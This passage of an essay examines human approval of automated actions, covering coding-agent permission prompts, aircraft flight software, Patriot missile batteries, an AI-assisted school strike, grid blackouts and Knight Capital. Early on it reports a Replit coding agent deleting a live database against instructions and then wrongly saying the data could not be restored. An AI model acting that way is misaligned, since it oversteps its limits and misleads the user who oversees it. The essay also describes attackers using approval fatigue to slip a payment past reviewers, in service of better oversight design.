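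*Let the Agent Do It?* also cites usage data showing that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because 93% of the requests may well be harmless. The share of harmful requests that people reject would be more useful. Knowing how long people look at a request before approving it would also help to separate quick but competent decisions from automatic ones, but published measurements are hard to find.

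Attention may also fade with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents, with at least ten reviews each, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Some of the rise in approval could be justified if the agents improved or the reviewers learned which ones to trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills a supervisor needs. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, and operators of robotaxi fleets could do the same.

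Many requests are hard to judge even for someone paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, but the script could do almost anything.

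An agent can do serious damage with one command. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. A permission system outside the agent could have blocked the command until he approved it, which his instruction could not do. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

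### Which actions need approval

Asking a supervisor to approve every action uses up the attention needed for the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has already approved hundreds of harmless ones and is likely to approve the next without reading it. The paper concludes that the safest policy is to ask about only some actions.

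Suppose an agent takes 6,000 actions in a month, of which 300 are irreversible. Ten actions are harmful, and six of those are irreversible. The user could approve every action, approve only the irreversible ones, or let the irreversible ones go ahead after ten minutes unless someone cancels them. These invented figures assume that a tired user catches 30% of harmful actions and an attentive one 80%, and that the user looks at only half of the delayed actions in time:

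| Policy | Actions checked | Time spent | Irreversible mistakes missed | Reversible mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 6,000, for 5 s each | 8.3 hours | 4.2 of 6 | 2.8 of 4 |
| Approve irreversible actions | 300, for 30 s each | 2.5 hours | 1.2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Delay irreversible actions | 150, for 30 s each | 1.3 hours | 3.6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions prevents the most permanent damage here and takes less than a third of the time needed to approve everything. This result depends on the assumption about fatigue, because a user who stayed attentive through all 6,000 requests would miss just as few irreversible mistakes and fewer reversible ones. At 30 seconds per request, though, that user would spend 50 hours checking.

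The policy also depends on the software recognising which actions are irreversible. If it wrongly labels a tenth of them as reversible, the user never sees those requests. Labels based on the command alone will often be wrong, because the effects may depend on a script that the command runs. It is safer to run an unfamiliar script on a copy of the files and show the user what it changed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers tended to approve carelessly except when inspecting changes to files, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

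*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving every step, including flagging irreversible actions and reviewing the agent's plan before it starts. Reviewing one plan can replace dozens of requests, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, so the software should ask for approval again if the agent departs from it.

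When a system acts unless someone cancels within a set time, the delay protects only against mistakes that someone notices in time. Cummings and Mitchell tested this arrangement on their simulated drones. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This version lost the least capacity, but waiting times still cut its predicted fan-out by 36%, mainly because operators failed to notice other problems. For weapons, requiring approval is the safer default whenever holding fire is safe.

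Delays are more useful when people can notice a mistake without reviewing a request. For example, the system can hide a deleted database immediately but keep the data for a week. The agent gets a fast response, and if the deletion was wrong, users will soon notice that their records are missing and someone can restore them.

A payment or an email can't usually be taken back in this way, so any delay has to come before the action. A ten-minute delay is reasonable for a routine email if the sender is at the computer. A large payment should wait for explicit approval, even overnight, because it is rarely due within minutes. The request should also go to someone who has few others to review. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately, and they could easily hide the payment they want approved in a long series of harmless requests.

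## Aircraft and weapons that acted fast on wrong information

When a machine acts on false information, the remedy may be more time or another source to check the information against. A US missile battery shot down a British jet in 2003, and a longer wait before firing would probably have saved it. Waiting would not have saved the passengers of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, because the sensor feeding the software gave wrong readings for nearly the whole of both flights.

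### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), records that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

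The flight computers had pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. In normal cruise the angle is 2 or 3 degrees. The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own data unit, and one of these units had started to mix false values with correct ones. It had probably labeled values from another measurement as angles of attack before sending them to the computers.

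The computers read all three angles 25 times a second and had two defences against a bad reading. If a value differed too much from the middle of the three for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. As soon as a value they were using differed too much, they also held the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. But they then accepted the next reading without comparing the three sensors again or applying the usual limit on how fast the angle could change.

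With Airbus's simulations, ATSB reconstructed how two short spikes got through:

| Time after the first spike began | Faulty unit's reading | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | False | 2.3°, the last good value |
| Before 1 s | Correct again, so the computer keeps trusting the unit | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and the 2.3° from another sensor |
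| 1.2 to 1.6 s | Still 50.6° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 s | Correct again | Falls gradually towards 2.3° |

The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike outlasted the hold by only 0.4 seconds. The limit on rapid changes had not applied when the false angle came in, but it applied afterwards and slowed the return to the true angle.

The pilots could not raise the nose during those 1.8 seconds because their sidesticks had no effect on pitch. They lost pitch control again for about 2.8 seconds in the second pitch-down. They had two minutes between the first false data and the first pitch-down, but they received many warnings, most of them spurious, and no fault light showed that the unit's air data was wrong. Airbus later gave crews a procedure for shutting down a unit with this fault. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, its crew switched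 off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft flew on normally.

Comparing the three sensors again at the end of the hold would have caught the error, because the other two were working and the computers took new readings every 40 milliseconds. The A330 also had a confirmation delay that would have blocked the command, but it applied only below 500 feet. There, the angle had to stay too high for two seconds before the stall protection acted, and the computer would have rejected the unit if a spike had lasted that long. Using the same delay in cruise would have slowed the response to a real stall, whereas another comparison would have taken almost no time.

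Spare computers didn't help either. During the first pitch-down, an internal monitor detected a discrepancy in the computer moving the elevators, and another computer took over. The second computer ran the same software, and less than three minutes later it passed on the same kind of false command.

The old filter waited long enough for an isolated spike to pass, but then accepted the next reading even if it was also wrong. The ATSB knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had affected an aircraft's movement, so the filter was reliable by ordinary standards. Airbus redesigned the processing of angle-of-attack data, and the data unit's manufacturer improved its fault detection.

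### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The reading from its left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees just after the aircraft left the ground.

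Both aircraft were 737 MAXs and had software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing had added it because the new model's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. The original version worked like this:

1. Read the angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the angle is too high while the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, tilt the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. One activation moves it by up to 2.5 degrees and takes about nine seconds.
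3. Stop if the pilot presses the trim switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases them, start again if the angle still appears too high.

Because of the fourth step, one false reading led to a long struggle. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to keep the nose up. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was so fast and so badly out of trim that they could not turn the manual wheel. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

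Boeing had classed a false activation as manageable on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly within seconds. The NTSB reviewed that assumption in 2019, and a US House of Representatives committee examined it in a report in 2020. What Boeing assumed was far from what the crews faced:

| | Assumed in certification | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of trouble | The stabiliser moves by itself | The same movement, plus a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds and altitudes |
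| Time to respond | About 4 seconds | More than 10 seconds for one of Boeing's own test pilots in a simulator |
| Knowledge | Existing training for a runaway stabiliser is enough | Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS before the first crash |

The first row matters most. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the broken sensor that would cause the movement. A broken sensor sets off several other alarms, and the pilots have to work out which to deal with first. As in the takeover studies, response times measured in a simple situation were poor predictors of response times in a complicated one.

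On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They cut the power to the stabiliser after several activations, but they had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help, and a safety case should not depend on having a third pilot.

Very little of this happened because the software acted too fast. If MCAS had waited a minute to confirm that the angle was too high, the Lion Air sensor would still have given the same false reading. Checking the other sensor would have exposed the error immediately. Boeing had also increased the largest stabilizer movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, and an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. The timing error was in what the design required of pilots, who had a few seconds to understand a failure and only five seconds between activations.

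The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors, and if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, it stays off for the rest of the flight. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

Comparing two sensors shows when they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the new software disables MCAS when they do. That is acceptable because the aircraft flies safely without MCAS. Under the expected-cost rule, the original software should have required strong evidence before acting, because a missed action did little harm and a false one could kill everybody on board.

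### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery had wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted by The Register (2004). The second was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, which Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile.

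The Tornado was descending towards the battery, and its flight path fitted Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria covered missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery also sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no valid answer. According to the ministry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

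Here a confirmation delay might well have prevented the deaths. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command's investigation, summarised in Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, blamed the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures in firing, which may clear the crew but does little to justify the procedures.

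The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, looked at the system as a whole. It identified three main shortfalls:

- **Identification:** the military "friend or foe" system performed very poorly, as it had already done in many exercises.
- **Shared information:** air-defence systems did not reliably exchange what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
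- **Automation:** Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board thought that this degree of automation would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but the attacks in Iraq were not heavy. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

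When so many friendly aircraft are flying, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms during the war, compared with nine real missiles. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, firing is justified only when the evidence is at least 4,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft. During a mass missile attack, missiles could outnumber friendly aircraft, and much weaker evidence would be enough.

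The operators were poorly prepared to question the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had faded. Someone with a minute to decide, no second radar picture and little practice at doubting the first one will usually accept the system's output.

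The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and recognised that this would require new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe return corridors for aircraft, which are a particularly good remedy because most of the work is done before the flight. If a battery's crew knows that friendly aircraft are using a corridor, it can be more careful there without using up the minute it has to decide.

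Patriot's automation also worked well against missiles. The system engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight definite successes and one probable one. Any added delay would have had to leave enough time to stop most of those missiles. Human judgement was not reliably safer. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and fired on it.

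### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, 120 of them children.

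As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation. Officials have said that by September the report had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it until after the elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials, and the full report could change this account.

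US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps select and coordinate targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

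Neither figure measures how long anyone spent checking the school. If ten people had split the approvals evenly around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, but the real number of reviewers is not public. Much of the checking could also have happened before the war.

The officials describe an accumulation of smaller errors:

- The military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the neighbouring base by 2017.
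- An analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database.
- Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this.
- The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise the targets.
- The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site.

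A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had been obliged to provide it earlier.

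The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

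If the officials' account is right, the central error was already years old when Maven processed it. An extra hour reviewing the same database entry would probably have made no difference, but a recent satellite image might have, because it would have shown painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The strongest argument that haste mattered is that it may have left no time to check such an image. Even this is uncertain, because the officials could not say whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised doubts.

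The check would have been feasible. If looking at fresh images takes ten minutes per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours (about 167 hours of work in total). The planners had a reason to strike many targets at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. But the building was a fixed target, and the planners could have excluded any unchecked site from the first wave.

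### When a human check is too slow

Military writers disagree about whether people should still approve each action when an opponent lets its machines act alone. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that human approval limits the whole process to human speed, however quickly AI gathers and analyses the information. An enemy that doesn't require approval could act many times before the first approval arrives.

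The article first applies its argument to cyber defence, where the data support it best. It cites a tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If a fix waits two days for approval, attackers may already be inside the system. Many defensive actions are also easy to reverse. If the software disconnects a healthy computer, the user loses some working time, so the software can act on fairly weak evidence and leave the review until afterwards.

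Others counter that approval under such pressure is often only a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that mistakes will follow. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* adds that people tend to trust machines even when warned not to. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of participants let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. The article also says that reviewers may be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

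The two sides agree more than they seem to. The Cipher Brief also questions the role of the human in the loop, because a reviewer who repeats the machine's work removes much of the machine's benefit, and there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't.

Checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. An analyst doesn't have to repeat Maven's work on 150 sources to see a playground in a photograph. But the check has to use information that the machine did not use, and it has to concern something the reviewer can judge in the time available. A person who sees only the machine's summary can do little more than agree with it, even with ten minutes to review it.

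How much time there is depends on the task, and above all on who sets the deadline:

| Task | What sets the deadline | Can a false action be undone? | Where human judgement helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | The missile, often within a minute or a few | No, if the target is an aircraft | Setting the rules beforehand and examining doubtful tracks |
| Isolating a hacked computer | The attacker | Usually | Reviewing the action afterwards |
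| Striking a mobile launcher | The target, which may leave within minutes or hours | No | Approving each strike with current images |
| Striking a fixed building | Mostly the attacker's own schedule | No | Checking the target independently before it goes on the list |

The case for acting without approval is strongest in missile defence, especially against a large attack. If 30 missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew that must approve each interception has an average of four seconds to do so. It would be more honest to treat this as automatic operation and have the crew focus on deciding when to switch it on. The Patriot incidents show the danger of leaving the same setting on when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. A battery could fire automatically during a mass attack but require approval to fire on a single unexpected track, at least when there is time to check it again.

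Putting people back in charge does not remove the time pressure. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. No AI was involved, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. In such decisions, better identification and an earlier warning would probably help more than giving a person the authority to fire.

An enemy's speed is a weak reason to rush planned strikes. A school or a barracks will be in the same place tomorrow, and an opponent's faster computers do not shorten the time available to examine it. Waiting can still be a military disadvantage, because the attacker may lose surprise and the people or weapons in a building may leave. But commanders should then have to show that the particular target is urgent, instead of relying on the speed of the campaign as a whole.

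The results in Iran also give little support to the idea that faster target lists win wars. According to O'Connor, 13,000 targets had been hit after a month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Producing targets faster has little military value when few worthwhile targets remain.

Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance in 2003, has since advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. For fixed targets, that seems too lenient about machine decisions, because a later check can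 protect only the next building. It is good advice for missile defence, where a crew may have no time to investigate an alarm but can find out the next morning what they fired at and change the settings before the next flight returns.

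## Power grids and markets where fast errors spread

In a power grid or a stock market, thousands of automatic systems respond to conditions that their own actions help create. A power plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high can raise the voltage at the plant next to it. A program that sells shares lowers the price that other programs respond to. The grid or market can therefore collapse even if every system follows its own rule correctly.

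Whether a chain of disconnections or sales dies out depends on how many further actions each action triggers on average. If that number is 0.5, the chain averages two actions, including the first. At 0.9 it averages 10, and at 0.99 it averages 100. Above 1, the chain can continue until there is nothing left to disconnect or sell.

The speed of a chain of disconnections determines whether anyone can interrupt it. Suppose one device disconnects and the number of new disconnections doubles at every step. If a step takes a minute, 63 devices have disconnected after five minutes, and operators may still be able to stop the spread. If a step takes a tenth of a second, about 2,000 devices have disconnected after one second, before operators can react.

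### Dependability and security

A protective relay monitors a power line, transformer or generator for faults such as short circuits. When it detects one, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment, which is called tripping. Engineers judge relays by their dependability, which means tripping when they should, and their security, which means not tripping when they shouldn't. In the terms used for cars, poor dependability causes missed actions and poor security causes false ones.

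Relays have to be quick, because a short circuit can wreck equipment or destabilise nearby generators in a fraction of a second. But a faster relay acts on less data. In North America, one cycle of alternating current takes 17 milliseconds, and switching a large piece of equipment can distort the current for several cycles. A relay that acts within half a cycle may respond to that distortion as if it were a fault. A more sensitive relay can also respond wrongly, because a heavy load may cross a threshold set low enough to detect a faint, distant fault.

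Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability, often by letting either of two relays trip a line. This makes sense if false trips are isolated, because operators run the grid so that it can lose any one component. Suppose a disturbance reaches 100 relays, each with a 1% chance of tripping falsely. If their errors are independent, five or more trip in only about one disturbance in 300, but if the same rare condition causes all their errors, all 100 trip together in one disturbance in 100.

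### The blackout of 14 August 2003

In 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people without power in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In its final report, published in April 2004, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had not noticed that its control-room alarms had failed.

| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
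| 3:05–3:41 | Three 345 kV lines sag into trees and trip, one of them at only 44% of its rated load |
| 4:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips although it has no fault |
| 4:09 | Two more lines in Ohio trip on heavy load |
| 4:10–4:13 | The failure spreads through the region and shuts down more than 500 generating units |

The first three trips were correct, because a line touching a tree is a real fault. The Sammis–Star trip was false, caused by a backup setting called zone 3. The task force regarded it as the point where a local problem became a regional cascade.

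The relay on such a line divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result, the apparent impedance, falls sharply. The relay reacts in three zones:

- **Zone 1** covers most of the relay's own line and trips immediately.
- **Zone 2** covers the rest of the line and a little beyond, typically after about a third of a second.
- **Zone 3** reaches across neighbouring lines, in case their own relays fail, and typically waits a second or more.

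To see a distant fault, zone 3 has to respond to a fairly high impedance, which a heavy load can also produce. Take a 345 kV line, where the voltage to ground is 199 kV, and an invented zone 3 setting of 80 ohms. At 1,000 amperes, the relay calculates 199 ohms and does nothing. If other lines fail, the current might rise to 2,500 amperes while the voltage drops by a tenth. The relay then calculates 72 ohms and trips the line. (Real relays also take into account the angle between voltage and current.)

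Zone 3 relays already had a confirmation delay, but the overload outlasted it. Each time a line tripped, its power shifted to the remaining lines and brought their relays closer to tripping.

Without these trips, operators would have had more time to respond. A line can usually carry an emergency overload for minutes before it gets too hot, and the task force's modelling suggested that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators might still have failed to do this, since they didn't understand the state of their grid. But once the zone 3 relays had started to trip, nobody had time to respond. The blackout interrupted about 61,800 MW of demand, most of it within seven minutes of the Sammis–Star trip.

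The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, had utilities review their zone 3 settings in 2004. Its later standard, PRC-023, became mandatory after federal approval in 2010. The standard's basic rule is that a relay must not trip when the line carries 150% of its emergency rating, even if the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal. For a line rated at 2,000 amperes, the relay must not trip at 3,000 amperes and 169 kV, which it would measure as 56 ohms. The invented 80-ohm setting would break this rule.

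A shorter reach makes the relay more secure but less dependable, because it may no longer detect a fault on a neighbouring line whose own relay has failed. Utilities can compensate by installing a second relay on each line and a separate scheme for breakers that don't open. This local backup is more expensive, but it doesn't depend on a distant relay to distinguish a fault from heavy load, which can also lower the measured impedance.

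### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal spread through high voltage instead of heavy load. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment in every cycle without delivering energy. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, so when it disconnects, the voltage rises for its neighbours.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the times of the main events. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) adds details from the panel's findings.

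| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates twice across the grid, and operators stop the oscillations with measures that also raise the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
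| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage, so the reduction in output also reduced absorption and raised the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that a 500 MW drop in output cut absorption by about 100 megavars. The Granada trip then removed another 165 megavars of absorption at once.

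About 42% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, was not connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and had to reconnect them by hand, which was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed when the frequency fell, but it couldn't stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage further.

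### Correct, premature and undetermined trips

A plant should disconnect when the voltage threatens to damage it, but Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The evidence supports different verdicts on different trips:

| Disconnections | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Granada, 355 MW | Premature | The 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, and the relay tripped without a delay |
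| Plants with thresholds below the required voltage, or without the required delay | Premature | Settings diverged from the rules |
| Plants with no voltage record from their connection point | Undetermined | Nobody can compare the voltage with the rule |
| Part of a 208 MW drop in small wind and solar output | Undetermined | Some units disconnected for unknown reasons |
| Rooftop solar panels that measured high voltage | Probably correct for the panels | Their inverters disconnect to limit the voltage in the building |
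| Plants that disconnected in the last seconds | Probably correct in many cases | Overvoltage was widespread by then |

The Granada relay protected a transformer and measured voltage on the 220 kV side, where it tripped at 10% above nominal. The 400 kV side was only 4.5% above nominal at the time. A fixed setting in the transformer accounted for some of the difference. The relay worked as configured, but a plant that the grid needed went offline while the grid's own voltage was acceptable. EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, describes the same pattern at shared substations that collect power from several renewable plants.

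According to Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, the final report on the blackout shows at least nine incorrect disconnections while the transmission voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica points out that operators plan for the loss of any one component, but at least nine were lost. It has an interest in blaming the plants, and it says that nothing attributable to it caused the blackout. But *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, by the Spanish government's investigators (Comité de Análisis), had also called some disconnections apparently improper.

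The count of improper trips doesn't show who was responsible, and ENTSO-E says its report is not meant to assign responsibility. The panel also lists as causes the manual reactors, conventional power stations that absorbed too little reactive power, and Spain's unusually high voltage limit. Spain sometimes allowed up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Some plants could therefore legally disconnect when the voltage reached the maximum that operators were permitted to allow. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had already asked to change the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

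Even well-documented trips took a long time to judge. The panel's first report, in October 2025, still gave no reason for the two trips at Badajoz, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Relays act in milliseconds, so investigators need records of the voltage where each relay measured it, but many plants lacked these records or were slow to share them.

### Would slower relays have prevented it?

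Albustami and Taha tested this on a computer model of a grid with 2,000 nodes, which they adjusted to resemble Spain's situation. One area contained 26 renewable plants, and the most exposed of them started only 1% of nominal voltage below its trip threshold. They then reduced the plants' output, as had happened on 28 April:

| Version of the model | Plants that tripped before the area split from the grid | Time from first trip to split |
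|---|---|---|
| Relays wait 1 second | 16 | 4.1 s |
| Relays wait 0.05 seconds | 26 | 2.3 s |
| 1-second wait, starting 2% below the threshold | 14 | 9.9 s |
| 1-second wait, starting 3% below the threshold | 4 | 17.2 s |
| 1-second wait, plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 0 | No split |

Waiting 20 times as long saved ten plants but gained only 1.8 seconds, too little time for any operator to act. Automatic voltage control could have responded in that time, since modern inverters react within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In the model, the plants that controlled voltage never reached their thresholds. A one-second delay helps if something lowers the voltage during that second, but most renewable plants weren't set up to do that on 28 April.

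The model differs from the real event in important ways. Its voltages rose more slowly than Spain's, it lost generation faster once the trips began, and a plant near Seville tripped first instead of the one near Granada. The exact number of plants means little, but the ranking is plausible. Removing the relays also prevented the plants from tripping, although the area still split from the grid more than a minute later. Removing them on a real grid would be dangerous, because a sustained overvoltage could destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

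### Knight Capital's missing server

Stock markets have the same kind of feedback, and they are useful to study because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second and program failures there don't kill anyone. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the country's stock markets. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

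1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones and stopped when it had filled the order.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the filled shares to another place in the software. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a retail trading programme on the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
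4. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg.

Only 212 customer orders went through the old code, but they produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. The exchanges worked correctly, matching each order they received.

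Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's engineers made the problem worse while trying to fix it. While the orders were still going out, they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Rolling back a bad update is a reasonable first response, but only if the earlier version is safe. Disconnecting the router from the market first would have given the engineers as much time as they needed, but Knight had no clear instructions on when to do that.

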